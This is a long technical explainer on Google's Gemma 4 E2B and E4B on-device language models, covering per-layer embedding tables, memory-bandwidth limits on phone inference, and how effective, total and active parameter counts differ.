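# Gemma 4 E2B and E4B: Google's "effective parameter" models for phones and edge devices

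## The small Gemma 4 models and the limits of a phone

Gemma 4 E2B and Gemma 4 E4B are language models that Google DeepMind built to run on phones, laptops and small single-board computers instead of in a data centre. They take text, images and audio and answer in text. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it on their own hardware. They are the two smallest members of Gemma 4, the current generation of a family that Google publishes alongside its proprietary Gemini models.

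Google released the Gemma 4 family on 2 April 2026. The launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, lists four sizes: E2B, E4B, a 26B "mixture of experts" model that uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, and a 31B "dense" model that uses all of them every time. The B stands for billions of parameters. The E stands for "effective", because Google's counts of 2.3 billion for E2B and 4.5 billion for E4B leave out large lookup tables in both models. The Next Web (2026) reported on launch day that the two small models are also the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, the next version of Android's on-device model.

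Google released all four models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The Decoder pointed out that earlier Gemma generations used Google's own, more restrictive licence. A developer who ships a Gemma 4 model inside a phone app no longer has to comply with those terms.

On June 3, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops. It falls between E4B and the 26B model in size and needs a machine with at least 16 GB of memory, according to *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* (Gangwar, 2026). Two days later, *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) introduced compressed versions of Gemma 4 models that need less memory. In July, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gave details of architecture and training that the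 launch announcement had left out.

No successor had appeared by early December 2026. In late November, Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still led with Gemma 4, and the new language models in EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) belong to Google's proprietary line. Google was also still building on E4B. On 1 December, *CellGemma* (Azizi and Barral, 2026) introduced a model that predicts how human cells respond to candidate treatments. *Google DeepMind's CellGemma Predicts How Cells React to Drugs* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model uses E4B's architecture.

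Most of the specification below comes from the model card, the fact sheet that Google DeepMind publishes with the download.

| | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (processing steps in sequence) | 35 | 42 |
| Model width (numbers that represent one token) | 1,536 | 2,560 |
| Context (prompt and answer together) | 128K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Inputs | Text, images, audio | Text, images, audio |
| Training data cutoff | January 2025 | January 2025 |
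| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Both models accept audio clips of up to 30 seconds. They process video as a series of still images, up to 60 seconds at one frame a second. Their knowledge cutoff is January 2025, fifteen months before launch, so they have no information about later events unless the prompt supplies it.

### One token's path through the model

A language model repeatedly computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text so far. Its parameters, also called weights, are the learned numbers used in that computation. Training starts with random values and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. The parameters stay fixed after training. A parameter in the usual 16-bit format takes two bytes, so a billion parameters take 2 GB.

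The pieces of text are called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, splits numbers into single digits, so "2026" becomes four tokens. It encodes characters outside the vocabulary as raw bytes, so it can represent any input.

If the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower stands in", the last token is "in". E2B's tokenizer replaces it with its number in the vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a row in a table. The row is a vector of 1,536 numbers, called the token's embedding. Training has arranged the table so that tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. The length of each row is also the width of the model. With 262,000 rows of 1,536 numbers, the table has 402 million parameters, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 400 million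 for E2B. E4B has a width of 2,560, so the same calculation gives 671 million, against a reported 670 million.

The vector then passes through 35 layers, and each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves from one token to another. The layer multiplies the vector for "in" by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Every earlier token has a key and a value too. The layer compares the query q with each key k by multiplying their entries pairwise and adding up the products, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

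weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

The output of attention is an average of all the values, calculated using these weights. In the example, the query for "in" might closely match the keys of "Eiffel" and "Tower", so the vector for "in" picks up information about which landmark the sentence describes. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, using different matrices. In most layers of E2B and E4B, these comparisons reach back only 512 tokens.

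The second part is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another large matrix to return to the original width. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the representation builds up from layer to layer. Unlike most models, E2B and E4B also give each token a small extra vector at every layer, which comes from the per-layer embeddings.

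After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the vector for "in" into 262,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the software converts these into probabilities. "Paris" should be near the top. With the settings that Google DeepMind recommends, the software keeps the 64 most probable tokens, narrows them to the smallest group that holds 95% of the probability, and draws one at random in proportion to its probability. If it draws "Paris", it adds that token to the end of the text and processes it in the same way, starting at the embedding table.

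Separate encoder networks convert images and sound into vectors of the same width as the text embeddings. An image takes up to 70 positions in the sequence at the coarsest setting and up to 1,120 at the finest. The model's layers then process those positions like any others.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Gemma 4 is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models. In the text part of such a model, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Adding "Paris" to the text therefore doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens such as "Eiffel" and "Tower". The software can, as a result, keep these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, and reuse them. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. The cache takes up more memory as the text gets longer.

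The cache divides the work into two phases that load the hardware very differently. In the first, prefill, the model processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process them together in each layer and fill the cache as it goes. In the second, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. A user experiences prefill as the pause before the first word and decode as the speed at which words appear.

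### What a phone can spare

A phone's RAM is its fast working memory, typically 8 to 16 GB in a recent device. Its flash is the permanent storage for photos and apps, commonly 128 GB or more. A downloaded model is stored in flash, and the app must load the parts the processor needs constantly into RAM.

The model shares that RAM with the operating system, the app on the screen and the apps in the background. When memory runs short, Android closes background apps to free some, and an app that uses several gigabytes for a language model may be the next one closed. The larger Gemma 4 models are therefore too big for phones. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 31B model's weights take 64 GB in 16-bit form and 19.2 GB after compression. The 12B model compresses to 7.65 GB, which suits a 16 GB laptop but would leave little memory for anything else on most phones.

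Memory is more limited for the accelerators, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic. These are the graphics processor (GPU) and, on many phones, a neural processing unit (NPU). Unlike a desktop graphics card, which has its own fast memory, a phone's accelerators mostly use the shared RAM, and the system or driver may let them use only part of it. The memory on the chip itself is much faster, but it holds only megabytes, far too little for a language model's weights.

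A phone's flash storage holds more than its RAM but is much slower to read. Good flash delivers a few gigabytes per second on long sequential reads, compared with several tens for RAM. A model that had to fetch all of its weights from flash for each token would be painfully slow.

Running a model also drains the battery and heats the phone. Moving each byte from RAM to the processor uses energy, and so does each multiplication. A phone has no fan, so it slows its processors when it warms up, and a model may not sustain for ten minutes the speed it reaches in the first ten seconds. In its launch announcement, Google says it kept the effective size of E2B and E4B small "to preserve RAM and battery life." Google also claims they use up to 60% less battery than earlier Gemma versions, but this is a best-case figure from a company that sells phones.

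### Why memory sets the speed of writing

It would be natural to assume that a faster processor makes a model write faster. During decode that is mostly untrue, and the reason is the path of the single token above. To produce one token, the model multiplies a vector by every matrix in every layer. The chip's own memory is too small to keep those matrices from one token to the next, so all of them have to come in from RAM again each time. That gives a ceiling:

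tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver in a second. If a model reads 1 GB of weights per token and the memory delivers 50 GB a second, the model can write at most 50 tokens a second.

The arithmetic takes far less time than loading the weights. If each weight takes up one byte, 1 GB holds a billion weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of two billion operations. An accelerator that performs 10 trillion operations a second finishes those in 0.2 milliseconds, but loading the weights takes 20 milliseconds. The accelerator is therefore idle about 99% of the time, and doubling its speed would not noticeably speed up the model.

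Prefill avoids this limit because the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. On the same hypothetical chip, a 1,000-token prompt needs about 200 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the chip can read the weights from RAM once for the whole prompt. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes at least 20 seconds. A faster accelerator therefore shortens the wait for the first word but does little to speed up the rest of the answer.

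Real phones stay below the ceiling because the model has to read the KV cache as well as the weights, other apps use the same memory, and heat lowers the clock speed. A drafter, a small companion model, makes it possible to get past the ceiling by predicting several tokens ahead. The main model checks them together in one pass, so a single reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

Fifty tokens a second is far faster than anyone reads, and even ten would be enough for a short reply. Generation speed becomes a problem when the model writes text that the user doesn't read. In Gemma 4's thinking mode, the model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and a 1,000-token trace at 50 tokens a second makes the user wait 20 seconds.

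To raise the maximum generation speed on a given phone, a developer has to cut the number of bytes read from memory for each token. One way is to store every weight in fewer bits, and halving the bytes doubles the maximum speed. The other is to reduce the number of weights the model must read in full, which normally means a smaller and weaker model. The embedding table is one of the largest single blocks of parameters in E2B, but the model reads only one row of it to look up a token. That row is 1,536 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes at 16 bits. Parameters in such a table take up storage but use almost no bandwidth, and they can stay in slow memory until they are needed. Google put a large share of the parameters of E2B and E4B into tables like this, called per-layer embeddings.

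## How per-layer embeddings work

An ordinary language model looks up a vector for each token once, before the first layer, and later layers get all their information about the token's identity through that vector. E2B does the same lookup but also fetches 35 shorter vectors, one for each layer. Each has 256 numbers, compared with 1,536 in the ordinary embedding. E4B has 42 layers, so it fetches 42 of these vectors. Google first used this design, called per-layer embeddings (PLE), in Gemma 3n, the predecessor of the two models.

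### From the lookup to the update

Take the token "stands" in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in". Call its number in the vocabulary t and its ordinary embedding x. Before the first layer runs, the model prepares a vector pₗ for every layer l by adding a row from that layer's table to a compressed copy of x:

pₗ = (RMSNorm(Pₗx / √1536) + 16 · Eₗ[t]) / √2

Eₗ[t] is row t of the table for layer l, and the factor of 16 is the square root of 256. Pₗ is a learned matrix that turns the 1,536 numbers of x into 256. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a typical size, so that neither part of the sum is much larger than the other. Adding two unrelated vectors of equal length gives a vector about √2 times as long, and the final division cancels that growth.

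The recipe comes from SemanticDiff's *[Gemma4] Add docstrings for Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE) pipeline*, which reproduces a change to the documentation of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models. The contributor wrote it because the design was complex and poorly documented, making it hard for other projects to implement correctly. The scaling of x and the division by √2 come from *[copilot generated] Gemma4 Per-Layer Embedding*, a machine-written analysis of one implementation.

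Layer l then runs its attention and feed-forward network as usual. The result is the token's current vector h, which by now contains information from the earlier words. From h the layer computes a gate, a list of 256 numbers that sets how strongly each entry of pₗ counts:

gate = GELU(Gₗh)

new h = h + RMSNorm(Uₗ(gate ⊙ pₗ))

Gₗ and Uₗ are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Uₗ projects the gated vector from 256 numbers to 1,536 so that the model can add it to h. The next layer starts from the new h. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) gives the same gating steps for a search model that Google derived from Gemma 4.

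The gate lets the model use the same table row differently depending on context. The row for "stands" is the same in "the tower stands in Paris" and "the food stands in Paris", although the word is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. Because the gate depends on h, it can let different entries of that row through in each sentence. This example shows what the arithmetic allows and isn't based on inspecting E2B's tables.

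The matrices Pₗ, Gₗ and Uₗ have 1,536 × 256 parameters each, or 13.8 million of each kind over all 35 layers. Together, the three kinds total about 41 million parameters, under 2% of E2B's effective count. The model reads them in full for every token, like its other weights.

Image and audio positions have no token number and therefore no table row. According to reading notes on Google's model card, the software uses the number of the padding token at these positions, a dummy token that normally fills unused space. Every image and audio position therefore gets the same table rows, so the billions of numbers in the tables add nothing specific to a particular image or recording. The per-layer vectors still vary, because the model computes the projection Pₗx from the image or audio vector itself.

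### Why flash storage is fast enough

The vocabulary has exactly 262,144 tokens, and each one has a vector for every layer:

E2B: 262,144 × 256 × 35 ≈ 2.35 billion numbers

E4B: 262,144 × 256 × 42 ≈ 2.82 billion numbers

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists nearly the same totals, 2,340 million and 2,820 million. At 16 bits per number, the tables take up 4.7 GB and 5.6 GB.

For each token, E2B reads only 35 × 256 = 8,960 numbers from the per-layer embedding tables, or about 18 KB at 16 bits. It also reads about 4.5 GB of other weights at the same precision, some 250,000 times as much. A phone that generates 52 tokens a second reads roughly 1 MB a second from the tables, and good flash storage can deliver a thousand times that. A 1,000-token prompt requires at most 18 MB, and usually less because common tokens repeat.

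Flash also takes longer than RAM to respond to each request, however small, but the design helps hide this delay. The Transformers library stores the tables side by side as one wide table, so one read can fetch all 35 of a token's vectors from a single row. The position of that row depends only on the token's number, so the read can begin before the first layer runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, the software can't know in advance which weights it will need, because each layer chooses its experts from a result it has just computed.

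Software can also keep the rows of frequent tokens in RAM. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this with a related design in *STEM* and found more than 80% of the rows they needed in a small cache. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, measured the slowdown from remote lookups on a much larger scale. They attached a table of 100 billion parameters to two server models, kept it in the computer's main memory, outside the GPU, and fetched rows while the first layer was running. Throughput fell by 1.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Main memory responds much faster than flash, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a phone.

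The saving in RAM also depends on the software. AI Engineer's *Inside Gemma 4* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Cassidy Hardin, notes that each implementation determines where the tables are stored. A program that loads the whole model into GPU memory uses several gigabytes of that memory for the tables.

### Reminders or extra storage

In the talk, Hardin credits PLE with the improvement over earlier small Gemma models, but offers no test that isolates its effect. *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4* (Grootendorst, 2026), also by a Google DeepMind employee, proposes a mechanism. As a token's vector passes through the layers, attention keeps mixing in information from other tokens. PLE supplies the token's identity again at each layer, so the model doesn't have to reserve part of the vector's 1,536 numbers for it and can use that space for context.

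Some evidence suggests that information from the first lookup does fade. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added very large embedding tables at the bottom of models built at Meituan, a Chinese technology company. In an early version, the output of the first attention step was about ten times as large as the embedding it was added to, and amplifying the embedding improved the model's predictions. The advantage of the large tables also shrank in deeper models, which the researchers had expected because less of the original signal reaches the upper layers.

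The tables could also help by storing more information. A token's row can hold facts that its ordinary embedding lacks, such as the capital of Spain for the token "Spain". Sadhukhan and colleagues showed this in their own models, which have a token table in some layers. They gave a model the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and replaced the vectors for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in every table. The most probable next word changed from Madrid to Berlin, even though the prompt was unchanged.

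The vectors in Sadhukhan and colleagues' design have far more room for facts than Gemma's. Each vector is as wide as the feed-forward network's inner layer and replaces the output of one of the network's matrices. Google keeps the whole network and adds a narrow side path. In Gemma 3n E4B, the inner layer is 16,384 numbers wide, while the per-layer vector has only 256 numbers. The Spain experiment therefore shows what such tables can store, but not how much Gemma's tables actually store.

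Reminding the model of a token's identity needs only the projection of x, since x already identifies the token, while storing extra facts needs the tables. Google has run a test that separates the two, though on EmbeddingGemma 2 and not on E2B or E4B. EmbeddingGemma 2 turns a text, image or clip into a single vector, so that software can search for similar items. Its text part has 271 million parameters.

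Schechter Vera and colleagues trained one version with both the projection and the tables, and another with only the projection. On a benchmark of image, video and document tasks, the version without tables scored 55.46 and the version with them scored 55.07. The version without tables also did better on text-only tests, where the team thought the tables might help most. They left the tables out of the released model.

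For that model, the tables did not justify the memory they used. The result is weaker evidence about E2B, because a search model only has to place similar items close together and never has to write out the name of a capital. The projection is also simpler in the search model, where x and the per-layer vectors both have 512 numbers, than in E2B, where it has to compress 1,536 numbers into 256. Much of the benchmark consists of images, for which the tables hold nothing specific, and the gap of 0.39 points is small. The comparison also had no version without per-layer vectors, so it can't show that the reminders themselves help.

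*Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (2026) reduced the PLE tables in Gemma 4 models almost a hundredfold. In E4B, each of the 11 million vectors shrank from 512 bytes to about five. The method stores one short code per token and gives each layer its own formula for turning that code into a vector. E2B retained 89.1% of its performance with this method. Coding every vector separately retained 79.3% at nearly the same size.

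A token's vectors in different layers therefore seem to have much in common. This suggests that the tables act more like a repeated reminder of the token than like 35 independent stores of facts. E2B still lost about a tenth of its performance after compression, so some of the removed detail was useful. It remains unknown how much performance the model would lose without the tables.

### Comparisons with ordinary models

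The clearest test of per-layer embeddings would be to train E2B and two ordinary models on the same data, one with 2.3 billion parameters and one with 5.1 billion. The smaller model would need about as much fast memory and computation as E2B, so comparing the two would show whether the embedding tables add anything. The larger model would show what the same number of parameters could do in ordinary layers. Google has published neither comparison. E2B's benchmark scores can't replace them because Google also changed the training and other parts of the design.

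Switching off the tables in a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one. *STAPLE* (2026) describes a method that adds token tables to 12 layers of an existing model and then continues its training. Removing all 12 tables afterwards cut the average score on ten benchmarks from 45.59 to 32.17. The score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 31 points, and scores on two programming tests fell by 27 and 23. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell by only 7 points.

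Cheng and colleagues found a different pattern when they switched off the table in one of their models. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because a single wrong step can ruin a long calculation, while guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test.

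Both experiments show that a model comes to depend on its tables during training, but not that the tables are necessary. The other weights had adapted to the tables, and a model trained without them would have learned to work another way.

Experiments that train models with and without lookup tables from scratch suggest that the tables help when computation is held constant. Sadhukhan and colleagues compared an ordinary model of 1.5 billion parameters with one that had tables in a third of its layers. The model with tables averaged 56.63 on eight common-sense tests, compared with 55.82 for the ordinary model, and used about 6% less computation per token. However, this gain of less than one point required more than five billion extra parameters, for a total of 6.75 billion.

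The gains were larger in their smallest models, which had about 350 million active parameters. The ordinary version scored 49.72, and a version with tables in half its layers scored 54.20. A version with tables in every layer but the first scored 53.43, so more tables weren't always better. The team also tried keeping the full feed-forward network and adding the table's vector inside it, which is somewhat closer to Google's approach. That version scored 50.60, slightly below the version that replaced a matrix in the same number of layers, which scored 50.90.

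*L³* (2026) tested models closer in size to E2B, with 800 million, 1.5 billion and 2.6 billion active parameters. At each size, models with one or two lookup layers predicted text better than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. However, these lookup layers can hold up to 512 vectors for a single token, while each of Gemma's tables holds one. The training runs were also short, at 10 to 30 billion tokens.

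Evidence on the 5.1-billion comparison is less direct. The large experiments that hold total parameters constant compare lookup tables with experts, the blocks in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, of which 3.8 billion were active. In one, they moved 5.7 billion parameters from experts to a lookup table. Liu and colleagues moved 31.4 billion of 68.5 billion parameters in the same way. In the results below, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and DROP tests reading with some arithmetic.

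| Test | Cheng and colleagues: experts only | With lookup table | Liu and colleagues: experts only | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 64.81 | 64.01 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 38.54 | 43.67 |
| DROP | 55.7 | 59.0 | 47.92 | 52.43 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 50.00 | 50.50 |

Models with tables did better on almost every test, including reasoning tasks, where stored facts should matter less. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the tables sparing the early layers some work. They cite an earlier study of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the vector at "Wales" represented a country. By the fifth it represented a royal title, and it didn't represent Diana until the sixth. A lookup can replace some of this processing. The vectors at layer 5 of their model with a table most closely resembled those at about layer 12 of the model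 without one.

E2B can't save layers in quite the same way. Both large experiments used n-gram tables, which look up short sequences of tokens, so "Princess of Wales" can have its own entry. E2B looks up one token at a time, so "Wales" fetches the same rows in "Princess of Wales" and "New South Wales", and the model's layers still have to combine the tokens to represent the whole phrase.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of table at equal size. Per-layer tables for single tokens did worse than one n-gram table at the bottom of the model, though these per-layer tables replaced part of the feed-forward network, unlike in Google's design. They then tried n-gram tables in every layer, which mostly did no better than the single table once the models grew wider or deeper. That counts against the idea that repeating the lookup at each layer helps in itself.

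Both teams found that a model can have too many of its parameters in tables. Cheng and colleagues got the best predictions when they gave the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are not used for any one token. Liu and colleagues recommend putting at most half of all parameters in tables. E2B's tables hold about 46% of its parameters.

These limits assume that a developer could use the same parameters for experts instead. That is rarely possible on a phone, because experts would have to be in RAM to run at a useful speed. An ordinary 5.1-billion-parameter model would probably outperform E2B, since it would apply all its parameters to every token, but it would need more than twice the fast memory and generate text at less than half the speed. An ordinary 2.3-billion-parameter model is the more relevant comparison for a phone, and the experiments at constant computation suggest that E2B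 would beat it, perhaps by only a small margin.

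## Effective, total and active parameters compared

Google gives two sizes for E2B, 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion total parameters. The effective count indicates how much arithmetic the model does for each token, and the total count indicates how much storage it takes up. Either count can be the better guide to how much fast memory the model needs, depending on the software that runs it.

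The total count includes every parameter in the model. The effective count, Google's own measure for E2B and E4B, covers the weights of the text model except the per-layer embedding (PLE) tables. The active count applies to mixture-of-experts models such as Gemma 4 26B A4B, where the A stands for "active", and covers the parameters the model uses to compute a single token.

### Adding up the parts

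The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* breaks each model down into components. The layer weights below are the matrices that the layers multiply by.

| Millions of parameters | E2B | E4B | 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 400 | 670 | 740 |
| Layer weights | 1,870 | 3,940 | 24,500 (2,800 active) |
| PLE tables | 2,340 | 2,820 | none |
| Image and audio encoders | 455 | 455 | 550 (image only) |
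| Sum | 5,065 | 7,885 | 25,790 |

For E2B, the token embedding and the layer weights add up to 2,270 million parameters, which matches Google's figure of 2.3 billion effective parameters. The per-layer embedding (PLE) tables and the encoders bring the total to 5,065 million, or 5.1 billion.

The same steps give E4B 4,610 million effective parameters and 7,885 million in total. Google rounds the total to 8 billion but gives the effective count as 4.5 billion, about 110 million less than calculated here. The technical report doesn't explain the gap. Leaving out the small matrices that feed the per-layer vectors into the model would account for Google's E4B figure but not its E2B figure. These matrices have about 83 million parameters in E4B, and excluding them would give 4.53 billion. Excluding them from E2B would give 2.23 billion, which rounds to 2.2 billion, lower than Google's figure.

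The published descriptions of the effective count are also slightly inaccurate. Google DeepMind's model card calls 5.1 billion the count "with embeddings", although the 2.3 billion effective parameters already include the token embedding. According to *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4*, the E refers to all parameters except the per-layer embeddings, which would make E2B a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Neither description accounts for the encoders. Text-only apps don't need them, but an app that handles photos and speech runs their 455 million parameters, which the effective count omits.

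Google counts the encoder differently in the 26B model. The model card's total of 25.2 billion parameters covers only the text part, and including the image encoder would raise it to 25.8 billion.

### Why only one kind of embedding counts

The token embedding and the PLE tables are both lookup tables, but Google counts only the token embedding toward the effective parameters because E2B uses it twice. E2B looks up one row at the start, then uses every row in the final multiplication that scores the vocabulary. For that multiplication, the processor has to read the whole table, which is about 0.8 GB at 16 bits.

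llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, uses Gemma 4's token embedding table for output as well as input when the model file has no separate output matrix (*gemma4.cpp*). This table holds about 18% of E2B's effective parameters, so leaving it out of the count would noticeably understate the computation needed to generate a token.

The model looks up one row per token in each PLE table and never multiplies by a whole table. A 1,000-token conversation therefore reads at most 1,000 of the 262,144 rows, less than 0.4% of the tables.

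The effective parameter count fits decode better than prefill. During prefill, when the model reads the prompt, it needs scores only for the first token after the prompt. In the final layer, llama.cpp therefore drops the positions that don't need a prediction and runs the large multiplication at the end only for the rest. As a result, most prompt tokens in E2B use about 1.9 billion parameters instead of 2.3 billion.

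### Active parameters in the 26B model

Gemma 4 26B A4B also uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, but the unused ones are in a different part of the model. Each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks called experts, and a component called the router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert, three times as large, runs for every token. Google puts the active parameters at 3.8 billion, although the components in the technical report add up to 3.54 billion.

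The report's two figures for the layer weights make it possible to estimate how many parameters the router chooses from. If R is the number in the 128 selectable experts and D the number in the other layer weights, then:

R + D = 24,500 million

R × 8/128 + D = 2,800 million

The solution is R ≈ 23,150 million and D ≈ 1,350 million. Each token therefore uses about 1.45 billion parameters from the selectable experts, and the next token may use a different 1.45 billion.

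At 16 bits, those parameters take up 2.9 GB. Reading them from flash at 3 GB a second would take about a second per token, and even at 4 bits it would still take a quarter of a second. E2B's table rows come to 18 KB per token, about 160,000 times less than the 2.9 GB.

Keeping only the experts in current use doesn't help much either, because the selection changes quickly. If the router chose evenly, each expert would have a 1 in 16 chance of being picked for a given token, and a (15/16)¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.2%, of going unused for 100 tokens. Real routers favour some experts, but processing a paragraph of text still uses most of the model.

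Google's documentation advises loading all 26 billion parameters. The AI company Aitherium reports in *Gemma 4 Hot-Swap* that its engineers took "4B active" as a guide to memory and set aside about 6 GB for the compressed weights. The weight file was 16.48 GB, and the server software crashed while loading it.

Some of the loaded weights can stay in a computer's main memory instead of on the graphics card. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp lists an option that keeps all the expert weights with the CPU. Andrews, in *Running Gemma 4 26B on an Old GTX 1080 with llama.cpp*, describes a setup that holds rarely used experts in main memory and sends them to an old graphics card when the model needs them. This works because main memory is much faster than flash, but a phone has no second pool of RAM to use this way.

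### What each count predicts

Computation per token depends on the effective parameter count in E2B and E4B and on the active count in the 26B model. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 4.5 billion operations in E2B and 9 billion in E4B, plus the computation for attention to earlier tokens. The 26B model takes about 7.6 billion, less than E4B, although it has more than three times as many total parameters.

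Less arithmetic doesn't guarantee more speed. FriendliAI reports that E4B generated about 9 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, while a Llama model of similar size generated more than 100. E4B's local and global attention layers use vectors of different lengths, which caused the server software vLLM to switch to much slower attention code. The gap was therefore due to the software rather than the model, and vLLM's developers were working on a fix.

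Download size depends on the total parameter count, since a phone has to store the embedding tables even if it seldom reads them. At 16 bits per parameter, E2B takes up about 10 GB and E4B about 16 GB. Compression reduces these sizes, but the tables still make up a large part of the file.

Accelerator memory use is harder to predict. In the 26B model, it depends on the total parameter count, unless the software moves experts out of accelerator memory. In E2B and E4B, it can depend on either the total or the effective count.

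None of the three counts reliably predicts quality. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives these scores:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion | 5.1 billion | 60.0 |
| E4B | 4.5 billion | 8 billion | 69.4 |
| 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 77.2 |
| 26B A4B | 3.8 billion | 25.2 billion | 82.6 |
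| 31B | 31 billion | 31 billion | 85.2 |

Computation alone doesn't determine the score. The 26B model beats E4B by 13 points while using fewer parameters per token, and it also beats the 12B model, which uses more than three times as many.

The scores rise with the total parameter count, but the models would be in the same order if the PLE tables were left out, with E2B and E4B still the two smallest. The trend therefore doesn't show that a parameter in a PLE table contributes as much to the score as any other. E2B's text part, including its tables, is the same size as E4B's effective part, which excludes them. Each has 4.61 billion parameters, but half of E2B's are table entries, and E2B scores 9 points lower. This comparison is loose because E4B also has 2.82 billion parameters in its tables.

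### Two official figures for memory

Google's technical report lists 4.6 GB as the memory needed to run E2B at 16 bits, while Google's documentation lists 11.4 GB.

The first figure, 4.6 GB, equals 2.3 billion effective parameters times two bytes each. It covers text only, so it excludes the encoders as well as the PLE tables.

The documentation calculates memory from the total number of parameters and adds 20% for "loading additional things". E2B's 5.1 billion parameters take up 10.2 billion bytes at two bytes each, or 9.5 GB if a gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes. Adding 20% gives 11.4 GB. The same calculation for E4B's 8 billion parameters gives 17.9 GB, which matches the documentation.

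| Model at 16 bits | Technical report | Documentation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4.6 GB | 11.4 GB | 2.5 |
| E4B | 9.0 GB | 17.9 GB | 2.0 |
| 12B | 24.0 GB | 26.7 GB | 1.1 |
| 26B A4B | 52.0 GB | 57.7 GB | 1.1 |
| 31B | 64.0 GB | 69.9 GB | 1.1 |

For the three larger models, the two sources differ by only about a tenth. The large gaps for E2B and E4B come mostly from the tables. The technical report gives a second figure for the 26B model, 7.6 GB, which counts only the active parameters, those the model uses for one token. The whole model would not fit on a graphics card with 8 GB.

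At 16 bits, E2B might run on an 8 GB card if the software keeps the embedding tables out of the card's memory. The effective parameters and the encoders take up about 5.5 GB, which leaves some room for the KV cache. With the tables, the weights take up more than 10 GB.

### Which software keeps the tables out

On a desktop computer with a separate graphics card, the software can save graphics memory by keeping the tables in main memory, which is usually larger and cheaper. On a phone, the CPU and GPU share the same RAM, so the software has to leave the tables in flash to save any memory.

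LiteRT-LM, Google's software for phones and small computers, keeps the per-layer embeddings out of memory and loads them dynamically, InfoQ (2026) reports. It relies on memory mapping, according to Hugging Face's *gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm*, a copy of the model card for the LiteRT-LM version. With memory mapping, the operating system treats a file in flash as if it were already in RAM, but reads a section only when the program accesses it. When memory runs short, the system can discard those sections because the originals are still in flash.

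Developers who retrain E2B and convert it themselves need to preserve this separation. Google's conversion instructions include a setting for this called "externalize_embedder". In the model card, Google promises large savings only "on some platforms", and its measurements of peak memory for the same E2B file range from about 0.6 GB on an iPhone to 3.5 GB on a Windows laptop.

llama.cpp offers a similar saving. Its Gemma 4 code stores the PLE tables separately from the layers and fetches only the rows it needs. A comment in the code places the calculations that prepare the per-layer vectors on the CPU, so the tables can stay in main memory while the GPU runs the layers. Debian's manual page shows that llama.cpp also maps the model file into memory by default, so the operating system can leave unused parts of the tables on disk.

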